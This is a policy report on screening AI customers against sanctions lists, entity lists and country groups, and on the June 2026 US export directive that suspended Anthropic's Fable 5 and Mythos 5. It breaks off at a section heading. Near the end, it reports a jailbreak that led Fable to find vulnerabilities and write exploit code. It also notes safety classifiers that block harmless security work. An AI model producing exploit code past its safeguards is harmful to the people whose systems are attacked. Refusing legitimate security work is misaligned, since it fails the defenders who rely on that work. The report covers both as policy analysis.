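# Using Government Country and Entity Lists to Decide Who May Access AI

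## The lists, the reports and how a customer is checked against them

Companies that build advanced AI models, and cloud companies that rent out the computers that models run on, decide whom to refuse partly by consulting government publications: lists of people and firms under sanctions, lists of firms that may receive American technology only with a licence, groupings of countries, and yearly reports on how states treat the people they govern. A know-your-customer (KYC) check means finding out who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Screening is the part of that check that compares the customer's name, location and owners with published lists. Governments designed most of these lists with banks, exporters and arms sales in mind, well before anyone sold access to an AI model. Most of the lists that matter here are American because the leading closed models, which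 customers can use but not download, are American.

### One applicant in Singapore

In a hypothetical case, a logistics-software company registered in Singapore asks an American developer for access to its strongest model through an API, which lets the company's programs send requests to the model and receive answers. Nobody at the developer has heard of the company.

The developer first confirms that the company exists. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists details that a provider might collect, based on banking practice: the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, tax number, directors and board members. The provider then compares the answers with government registries, since applicants can give false information. Most companies should have these details ready because their banks have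 already asked for them.

Directors may run a company on someone else's behalf, so the developer next looks for its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately hold or control it. Egan and Heim take their definition from a US Treasury rule, which counts anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25 percent of it. The developer also looks for the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership. Suppose two founders living in Singapore hold 40 percent of the applicant and a holding company in Shenzhen holds the other 60 percent.

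The developer now has a handful of names to screen, and its software will return possible matches, many of them false. The Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), recommends first establishing which list, and which agency's, produced the match. If a founder shares only a surname with an entry, OFAC does not consider the match valid. If more than the surname matches, the person checking compares the whole entry (address, nationality, passport number, date and place of birth, aliases) with what the developer knows, and asks the customer for any missing details. In *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?*, OFAC acknowledges that software flags transactions unrelated to its targets, and advises firms to contact it before blocking anything unless they have an exact match or other inside knowledge.

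In the place check, whether the applicant counts as Singaporean or Chinese depends on whether a given rule goes by registration, headquarters or ultimate parent. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most American export controls, sorts countries into lettered groups. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* puts Singapore in groups A and B and in none of the restrictive D groups. It puts China, where the holding company sits, in Country Group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries. But BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued in November, lists Singapore, along with Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, as a country with a higher than normal risk that someone will divert advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips there unless the recipient is American or has an American ultimate parent.

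The developer also asks the company what it wants the model for. The company says it wants to write code and translate shipping documents, which is plausible but proves little. Egan and Heim admit that cloud providers can collect such statements far more easily than they can verify them, and some providers sell "confidential" computing, in which even they cannot see the customer's data.

After the check, someone has to decide whether to grant access, grant it with limits, ask for more documents, or refuse. The developer may wrongly serve a harmful customer, meaning one that will use the model to do serious harm or pass it to someone who will, or it may wrongly refuse a harmless one. A looser name match or a wider definition of a risky country makes the first error less common and the second more common. When harmful applicants are rare, this means refusing many harmless customers for each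 additional harmful one stopped. Suppose 10 applicants in 10,000 are harmful, and a screen flags 8 of them along with 1 percent of everyone else. About 100 of the roughly 108 flagged applicants are harmless. If the developer refuses everyone flagged, it turns away roughly a dozen harmless customers for each harmful one it stops, and it still serves two harmful ones. These figures are made up, but they illustrate why OFAC wants a person to look at the matches. The developer is also more likely to hear about wrongful refusals, because a harmless company can complain, while a harmful one that gets in has every reason to keep quiet.

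Customers need to be checked again after approval, because both customers and lists change. Egan and Heim recommend that providers watch for use that does not fit the customer's stated purpose. The Pentagon published a new list of Chinese military companies in February 2026, withdrew it within an hour, and in June issued another that contained many of the same additions. A developer that screened its customers only in March would have missed those companies.

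### Who compiles each source, and what follows from a match

The sources look alike in screening software, where each produces a flag. In law they have little in common.

| Source | Who compiles it | Test for inclusion | Way off | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDN List (Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons) | OFAC, in the Treasury | Acting for, or under the control of, a targeted country; or conduct such as terrorism or drug trafficking that a sanctions programme covers | Petition to OFAC | Assets blocked; Americans may generally not deal with the party |
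| Entity List | Committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury | Reasonable belief that the party is involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of it | Written request; unanimous vote | Licence needed to send the party whatever items its entry specifies |
| Military End-User List | The same committee | Armed forces, national police, intelligence bodies, or anyone whose work is meant to support military uses, in certain countries | Written request arguing that the party is no military end user; unanimous vote | Licence needed for a set range of items, with a presumption of refusal |
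| 1260H list | The Pentagon | Chinese state or military ownership, control or affiliation, or a contribution to "military-civil fusion", together with operations in the US | Pentagon drops the name from a later list | Pentagon may not buy from the party |
| Country Group D:5 | Commerce, following the State Department | A US arms embargo on the country | State Department ends the embargo | None alone; other export rules refer to it |
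| State human rights reports | State Department | No test: the reports cover nearly every country | None | None |

An SDN listing has the broadest effect. The list includes companies and individuals that act for targeted countries, as well as terrorists and drug traffickers who do not, according to a summary that RPI, an American university, provides for its staff. The ban on dealing with listed parties covers services as well as goods, so an American developer cannot serve an applicant on the list unless OFAC gives it a licence. OFAC also treats a company as blocked when blocked parties own at least half of it. Commerce wrote a similar ownership rule for its own lists in 2025, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

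The 1260H list, named after a section of a 2021 defence act, is near the other end. Cleary Gottlieb (2026), a law firm, counts nearly 200 names on the June version, which added Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree and removed ten others. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon generally may not contract with these companies or with firms they control, and from June 2027 it may not buy their goods through a contractor either. Other American laws have begun to use the list, for instance in federal biotechnology purchasing. None of these rules forbids a private company from selling Baidu a subscription. The criteria are also broad. A company can qualify as a contributor to military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of joining civilian and military industry, through a government award for promising small firms or an address in a designated zone. A 1260H match means that the Pentagon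 sees a connection to the Chinese state or its military industry, but the developer has to find out for itself how close that connection is.

The two Commerce lists fall between these. The Entity List began in February 1997 as a warning about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction, and BIS's *Entity List* records how the grounds for listing later widened to national security and foreign policy generally. BIS specifies in each entry which items need a licence and how it will judge applications, so the consequences vary. An entry can be an address with no name if BIS believes that several listed companies share the building or does not know who occupies it. The developer therefore has to screen the Singapore applicant's office address as well as the people.

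The Military End-User List is incomplete by design. BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* requires an exporter to get a licence for the specified goods whenever it knows that a Chinese buyer is a military end user, even if the buyer isn't listed. The exporter has to determine the buyer's status itself, and finding no match on the list is no defence if the exporter knew the buyer was a military end user. The same rule covers Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, but Commerce puts the Russian and Belarusian military users it names on the Entity List instead. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 744*, a reprint of the regulations, shows that the listed names still carried a licence requirement in August 2026.

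According to BIS, the committee that keeps both Commerce lists can add a party by a majority vote of its agencies but can remove one only by a unanimous vote, though a dissatisfied agency may take the dispute as high as the President. A listing therefore means that most of the agencies once had grounds for suspicion, but it may remain only because one of them objects to removing it. The committee reviews entries regularly, and a listed party may ask to be removed, but it cannot use the ordinary appeals procedure if the committee refuses.

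The Treasury's procedure is more open. Global Sanctions' *US De-listing* gives two grounds for seeking removal from the SDN List, that circumstances have changed or that OFAC had an insufficient basis for the listing. A party listed under several sanctions programmes has to satisfy the criteria of each, according to OFAC's *Quick-Reference Guide*. A party whose petition is denied may apply again, though OFAC expects new arguments or evidence. In June, OFAC opened an online portal for these petitions (OFAC, 2026). A listed party can also use it to request an unclassified summary of the case against it, though the full file may stay classified. A developer checking a customer usually sees only a name, some identifying details and the programme under which OFAC acted.

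Country Group D:5 lists countries, not companies. Commerce copies it from the State Department's arms embargoes, and the State Department's list prevails where the two differ. The group includes China, Russia, Somalia, Haiti and Zimbabwe, which the United States stopped arming for very different reasons, few of them related to computing. A customer cannot petition to be removed from a country group. Membership has an effect only when another rule refers to it, as the November 2026 chip rule does.

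The State Department's annual *Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* are even less like a blacklist, because they prohibit nothing. Since the 1970s, American law has required the department to report to Congress on human rights abroad, and the reports describe practices such as arbitrary detention, torture, censorship and surveillance in each country. They mainly cover the conduct of governments, so they are much more relevant to an application from an interior ministry or a police supplier than to one from a logistics firm. People disagree about how far the reports can be relied on.

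### Why an Entity List entry has not clearly barred use of a model

If the screening software finds the Shenzhen holding company, or the applicant itself, on the Entity List, it is doubtful that the developer needs a licence to serve the applicant. The licence requirement applies to exporting, re-exporting or transferring an item, and a customer who types a question into a model on an American server receives no copy of the model.

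BIS has addressed remote computing in three advisory opinions, each a reply to a particular inquiry. In the first, BIS (2009) told a company asking about cloud computing that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The service therefore fell outside the export regulations, and the provider had no duty to ask a customer's nationality. But if the provider also sent the customer controlled software, or manuals that were not public, it would be exporting those. It also needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or on missiles in certain countries. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability. BIS added that the Treasury might separately require a licence to serve some places or people, which is why the SDN List applies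 to a remote service even where the Entity List may not. Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* concludes that a provider does not have to monitor its servers but is responsible for what it does know.

The 2011 opinion is usually grouped with the other two, but it is less relevant because it did not address customers' use of software. It concerned a cloud provider's own foreign technicians, who might see controlled material that customers had stored. In a passage that the Export Law Blog quotes, BIS reasoned that since the provider is not the exporter of that material, letting a foreign administrator monitor it is not an export.

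The closest precedent for an AI model is BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). It concerned customers who sent data to a finished program on the seller's server and got processed data back, without downloading the program. BIS found no export of software, even when the user was a foreign government, but added that "there may be export of technology in this context". That reservation was minor for the programs of 2014. A language model, however, can write out technical instructions at length, and "technology" in export law includes information needed to develop or produce a controlled item. The opinion does not settle whether sending such instructions to a listed company would be an export of technology.

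For years industry treated the matter as settled. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that companies relied widely on the three opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. That same month, the Commerce Secretary sent the developer Anthropic a letter that treated access through an API as something he could license. Mayer Brown's lawyers saw a bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, as a sign that Commerce lacked this power. The bill would expressly grant authority over remote access, and Commerce would hardly need it if it already had that authority. The inference is fair, though legislators sometimes write a statute to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

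Under the rule of November 2026, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data center supplying large amounts of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined capacity. The law firm Wiley says in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that this narrows the old exemption considerably but does not overturn it. The licence requirement applies to the chips and to the data center that rents them out, and an ordinary customer sending questions to a finished model is only distantly connected to either. The same rule also cancelled a never-enforced control on model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained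 model, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A developer that finds an applicant on the Entity List therefore has a good reason to investigate further, but it is uncertain whether the developer has a legal duty to refuse access.

### A design for cloud providers, and the rule proposed in 2024

Egan and Heim identified this gap in 2023, when Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips could still rent them. Their paper remains the fullest early design for closing it. They argued against banning Chinese customers from American clouds, because a provider can see how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any time, whereas an exported chip cannot be taken back. They thought a ban would give up this advantage and send the customers elsewhere.

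Their scheme would have applied only above a threshold of computing power. They suggested setting it at first around the amount used to train GPT-4, so that the scheme would affect a handful of customers who could afford the cost. Above the threshold, a provider would identify the customer and its owners, ask its purpose, keep records, monitor use in broad terms and report high-risk customers to the government. A separate change to the export rules would forbid providing that much computing power to companies on the Entity List without a licence.

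The signs of high risk they proposed go well beyond lists:

- presence on the SDN List or the Entity List, or among other parties barred from buying advanced AI chips;
- strong links to a country of concern, such as an owner who lives there, a board with significant ties to it, a director currently affiliated with one of its research institutions, internet addresses that originate there, or large flows of data to or from it;
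- funding from an unclear source;
- a home country on the high-risk list of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering (in August 2023 North Korea, Iran and Myanmar);
- a request for far more computing power than the most advanced models of the day typically need.

Several of these signs would flag many harmless people. A visiting professorship in Beijing or a branch office in Shanghai is ordinary in international business, and the Singapore applicant, with its Shenzhen parent, would show more than one sign before anyone had looked at what it does. Egan and Heim limited the harm by making a match a reason to report, whereas a bank's customer on the SDN List gets no service. A developer that used the same signs as grounds for refusal would have a much harsher system than the one they designed.

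They also drew some discouraging lessons from banking. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led them to comply. Once banks did report transactions above $10,000, some customers split their money into smaller sums, and an AI developer might likewise split a training run across several providers. Catching that would require the providers to share information, which antitrust law may restrict. Compliance with financial-crime rules cost American institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. They also stated that their scheme covered customers who build models and left out those who only use them, such as the applicant in Singapore.

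In January 2024, acting on an executive order from three years earlier, the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). It would also have let the Commerce Secretary impose prohibitions or conditions on customers from particular countries. The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", which the department defined by the customer's ability to run software "that is not predefined", as quoted in Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024). A rented server fits that definition, but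 access to a finished model through an API appears not to.

Commerce appears never to have completed or formally withdrawn the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a public database of AI laws, still classed it as a proposal in March 2025. The November 2026 chip rule now serves part of the same purpose by requiring data centers abroad and chip exporters to look into who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Sanctions law still applies in full to the company in Singapore that only wants to query a model, and most of the other questions the company has to answer come from the developer's terms.

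## What access rules test: place, nationality, ownership or conduct

Developers' terms and government rules sort customers by five different facts, which people often confuse in public discussion. When an official or a journalist calls an AI customer "Chinese", the word may mean that its staff are in China, that they hold Chinese passports, that its head office is there, that Chinese shareholders own it, or that it works for the Chinese state. Some of these can be true of a customer while others are false, as with the logistics company in Singapore.

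| Test | Question | Answer for the Singapore applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Where is the person using the model? | Singapore |
| Nationality | What citizenship does that person hold? | Unknown; the founders live in Singapore, which does not settle it |
| Headquarters | Where does the customer, or its ultimate parent, have its head office? | Singapore for the customer, Shenzhen for the parent |
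| Ownership | Who holds the shares, and how many? | A Shenzhen holding company has 60 percent, the founders 40 percent |
| Conduct | What does the customer do with the model? | Nothing yet; it plans to write code and translate shipping documents |

### What each test can tell a developer

Place is the easiest test to apply, because a developer can estimate a user's location from an internet address without asking the user anything. The argument for it is that a developer can hardly enforce its terms against somebody in China or Russia, and that anyone there is within reach of the local intelligence services. Location is a poor guide to these risks when the people who benefit from the access are somewhere else. Megaspeed International, a company in Singapore, supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, and American investigators are looking into whether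 it diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A location check would have shown only a Singaporean firm with machines in Malaysia. The test also blocks people nobody is worried about, such as a Danish engineer on a business trip to Shanghai.

Export law has long contained a nationality test, the "deemed export" rule. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, explains that if an engineer in Ohio gives controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule presumably exists because people may take their knowledge back to their home countries, or be pressured by their governments. But nationality is weak evidence of what a particular person will do. Many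 of the people who build and secure American models are foreign citizens, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) warned that a control based on citizenship might exclude the researchers needed to fix the problem that prompted it. The legal category also matches these concerns poorly, because it defines a "foreign person" as anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an entity incorporated outside the United States. That definition includes a Canadian paralegal in Toronto but not a Delaware company wholly owned by a Beijing group.

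The location of a head office matters because the managers who run the company work there, and the local government can give them orders. The Commerce Department has used this test for advanced chips since November 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. An exporter needs a licence to send such chips to a company whose ultimate parent has its head office in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company operates. A German maker of dental scanners that a Hangzhou group bought ten years ago would fail this test, even if its engineers only wanted help with scanner software. A Hangzhou company whose founder moves its head office to Singapore may pass, even if the laboratory and most of the staff stay behind.

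An ownership rule is harder to avoid by moving an office, because shareholders keep their rights wherever the office is. A majority owner can usually replace the board and demand the company's data. But a percentage is only a proxy for control, and owners can arrange their shareholdings to stay below a threshold. If the Shenzhen holding company cut its stake in the logistics firm from 60 percent to 49, and kept a veto over the budget and the firm's only large loan, little would change in practice. A majority owner can also be an investor who collects dividends and takes no part in running the company.

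Conduct is closest to what developers fear, but a new customer has no conduct to examine, and attackers and defenders often make the same request. Someone who wants to break into a program and someone who wants to fix it both start by asking where its flaws are. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's classifiers, small AI systems that monitor a large model's traffic and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless in order to let fewer dangerous ones through, so they sometimes block ordinary security work. A developer also sees only part of what a customer does. It can't tell, for example, to whom the customer forwards an answer.

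### The terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

All three companies first restrict access by place. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, for instance, incorporate its supported regions policy, which limits use of its models to certain countries and territories. The same policy applies to consumers.

In 2025 Anthropic found that companies from unsupported regions were still using its Claude models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, published on 4 September, therefore bars organisations controlled through ownership from an unsupported region, "regardless of where they operate". The ban includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. The Treasury's rule is slightly stricter, as it also covers a company owned at exactly 50 percent. Anthropic gives majority ownership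 as one example of control, so a smaller stake with veto rights might also count. The announcement does not mention the citizenship of individual users. A lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* called it the first formal, public prohibition of this kind by a major American AI company. The firms it could affect include ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

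Anthropic's main argument is that authoritarian states can legally compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It thinks these companies would struggle to refuse, wherever they operate and whatever their employees want. Anthropic cited no case in which a state had made such a demand of an Anthropic customer. With a subsidiary in Singapore, the demand would also have to pass through the parent company, which may or may not run the subsidiary closely. The announcement raises a separate concern that Chinese firms could use Claude to advance their own models and "compete globally" with American and allied companies. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in preventing that, and a firm could use Claude this way without any pressure from its government.

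OpenAI, by contrast, in effect tests place first and then conduct. It blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. In 2026, it acted on conduct by suspending API access for users linked to Alibaba whom it suspected of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." The question was about Chinese-owned companies, so the statement confuses nationality with ownership.

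Google takes a similar position. It offers its AI services in markets including Singapore and Hong Kong, under usage policies that forbid distillation. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, it also concedes that geographical limits alone will not stop sophisticated actors. Google treats Hong Kong differently from the US government, whose export rules count it as part of China and therefore as part of Country Group D:5.

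So OpenAI and Google could accept the logistics company, as they have accepted the Singapore arms of much larger Chinese groups, while Anthropic would have to refuse it because of its parent. Which policy is better depends largely on the kind of misuse. Distillation and attempted cyberattacks take place on the developer's own servers, where monitoring has some chance of catching them, so for those harms an ownership ban turns away many customers the developer could have monitored instead. Monitoring doesn't help with legal compulsion. If officials order a company to hand over software it wrote with a model's help, the handover happens months later and outside the developer's systems. An ownership rule addresses that case, but it also shuts out all the companies it covers that would never receive such an order. The better policy also depends on how capable the model is. According to The Next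 Web, Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the most advanced models kept from Chinese firms wherever they log in. That is easier to defend for a model that can find new ways into a power grid than for one that translates invoices.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

For 18 days in June 2026 the American government imposed a nationality test on two of Anthropic's models. The company had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable went on general sale with heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as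 an order to suspend access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees.

The June letter was an is-informed letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Companies that sell semiconductors and chipmaking equipment receive such letters fairly regularly. Those letters concern specific counterparties and often precede a public restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The June letter instead applied to every foreign person. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, based it partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The lawyers at Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that regulation.

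Within hours Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An account with a developer typically includes an email address, a payment card and a record of IP addresses, none of which establishes citizenship. Checks on business customers don't help much either, because a company's registration papers and list of owners don't show the citizenship of the employee using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised both developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls for this.

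The danger that prompted the letter had little to do with nationality. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, a "jailbreak", that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein. Anthropic answered that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had a large financial interest in the results of those tests. If the results were right, though, barring foreigners from Fable denied them nothing they could not get elsewhere. If Sacks was right, an American criminal with the same jailbreak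 was as dangerous as a foreign one, yet the letter did not bar Americans, who lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users.

CEPA observed that the shutdown hurt people who defend computer systems. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down.

Lawyers also doubted that Commerce had the power to do this. Its older opinions on cloud computing suggested that it did not, and the Harvard Law Review essay adds that the deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology or source code. Someone who sends Fable a question sees neither its weights nor its code. Commerce might reply that a patient user can extract the model's abilities from its answers through distillation. But the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can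 work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein thought the government had a better argument if it treated answers that help with cyberattacks as controlled "technology", a possibility that BIS had left open in 2014. Lutnick's letter, however, applied the licence requirement to the models regardless of what they were asked.

The letter also went through less review than an Entity List entry, which requires a majority vote of several departments. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risks and named Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that makes such assessments.

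### From a ban on foreigners to a list of partners

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the entities named in an annex "and their foreign national employees", and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick called them "trusted partners". He did not mention Fable, so for a few days Mythos 5 was back in use at selected institutions while Fable, the more heavily guarded model, remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown reports that it did so at the government's request.

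Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, writing that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reported that Anthropic had by then made several security commitments and trained a new classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic restored Mythos only to the approved American organisations and continued to consult the government about whom to add, so the list remained in use after the legal requirement that had produced it ended.

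An approved list such as Lutnick's annex excludes an unknown logistics company until someone finds a reason to trust it, whereas a blacklist such as the SDN List or the Entity List lets it in unless someone has already found a reason to name it. With a blacklist, the government has to find the harmful firm, which may have changed its name more than once. With an approved list, the harmless firm has to make itself known in Washington, which is easier for a bank or an electricity company than for a start-up.

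An approved list is also harder to evade. A firm on a blacklist can register a new subsidiary and apply again, but a new subsidiary would not be on an approved list. An intruder has to go through an institution that is, by stealing a password or getting someone hired, so the list depends on how well each member knows its own people. By admitting the members' foreign employees, Lutnick in effect replaced the nationality test for them with the employer's judgment. This also solved the practical problem that had forced the shutdown, because Anthropic only had to recognise about a hundred institutions.

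An approved list shuts out many harmless customers. In the made-up pool of 10,000 applicants, 10 of them harmful, the ordinary screen refused about a dozen harmless customers for each harmful one it stopped. An approved list of 100 harmless names would stop all ten harmful applicants but also refuse 9,890 harmless ones, nearly a thousand for each harmful one. That may be justified for Mythos, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and which relatively few organisations need. It makes little sense for a general model with hundreds of millions of users.

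Approval also doesn't prove that a partner is safe. According to Semafor, American officials worried before June that one of the Mythos partners Anthropic had chosen, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China. The government and the developer reached different conclusions about the same firm, and no published standard for a "trusted partner" existed to settle the disagreement. A place on the list may not last, either. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements. European officials complained of depending on decisions in Washington.

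An executive order of 2 June set out a more regular procedure for giving trusted partners early access. Developers may voluntarily show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and choose with officials which partners get it early. It is unclear how voluntary this is, because Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. Rasser (2026) objects in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government still lacks a standard way to evaluate such risks and a proportionate remedy when it finds one.

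### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

When Commerce next wrote a general rule about remote access, it chose a different test and a different object. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 concerns chips. Its purpose, as described in Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI in general.)

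The test is where a company has its headquarters, as it already was for chips sold directly. BIS (2026) had reminded exporters that spring that the older requirement still applied. Under a January rule, BIS had also begun asking applicants for certain chip licences to list any remote users who were in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there. But a Malaysian data center could still buy chips for itself and rent them to a Chinese company. The new licence requirement covers such rentals above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on, so the threshold is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Training a leading model takes far more chips than that, but an ordinary business renting a few machines would fall well below the threshold.

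An operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's workload across several sites, because data centers that share their workload over a network count as one, as Morrison Foerster explains. The requirement also applies to later transfers of the chips, including a change of use, so an owner who switches from Japanese to Chinese customers may need a licence at that point. Data centers that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects industry to dispute the threshold and the method of adding up sites, among other points.

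Whether a licence is necessary depends on where a company is headquartered, but BIS also expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the restricted countries (rule quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A compliance officer therefore has to trace the company's shareholders as well as check where it is headquartered.

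The separate licence requirement for chips bound for Singapore and the four other countries with a higher risk of diversion tests place, since it applies whether or not a Chinese company is involved. The exemption for recipients with an American parent adds a test of headquarters, though the exporter must report each exempt transaction. Two neighbouring data centers in Johor, Malaysia, can thus face different rules for the same chip. The exemption rests on the plausible assumption that an American parent will keep better watch over its machines, but that assumption doesn't address who rents them. The rule's threshold for Chinese customers applies to both data centers.

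The same document formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with countries in tiers, and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and commentators then wrote as though it were gone, but it stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. BIS has now removed most of it, including the entry for model weights, but kept a few provisions on chips. No entry in the export regulations now names AI models as such. Commerce could presumably send another developer a letter like the one of 12 June, but the same doubts about its power to do so would apply.

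The November rule changes little for access to a hosted model. If the logistics company rented 800 H100s in Johor to train a large model, the data center's supplier would need a licence because the logistics company's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. For a customer that only sends queries, the question of whether the data center was providing computing power "for" it would arise only if those queries kept hundreds of chips busy. The logistics company wants to send a few thousand questions a day about shipping documents, and whether it may do so depends on the developer.

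## Subsidiaries, part-owned companies and resellers

If the Commerce Department put the logistics company's Shenzhen parent on the Entity List, the company in Singapore would still not be on it. The law treats a company as a person separate from its shareholders, able to sign contracts, own property and go bankrupt without them, and an entry on the list normally names one such person. Commerce applied a "legally distinct" standard for years, and applies it again while it keeps its newer ownership rule suspended. Under this standard, a listing does not extend to a subsidiary with its own registration, but it does extend to a branch in the same country, because a branch is part of the company even if it trades under another name.

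In the newer rule (Federal Register, 2025), BIS conceded that the old standard could let listed companies set up new companies to buy what they could not buy themselves. BIS had responded by listing the new companies in one rule after another, but nothing stopped the owners from registering more. Exporters still cannot ignore a buyer's ties to a listed company. Kharon, a firm that traces company ownership, cites BIS guidance that dealing with a subsidiary that acts as a front for its listed parent would probably break the law. An exporter who knows that a buyer is an affiliate should also check that the goods are not meant for the listed company. For chips, this means finding out where the shipment goes, but the check is much harder for a model's answers because an employee can paste them into an email.

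### How 35 percent and 15 percent add up to a listing

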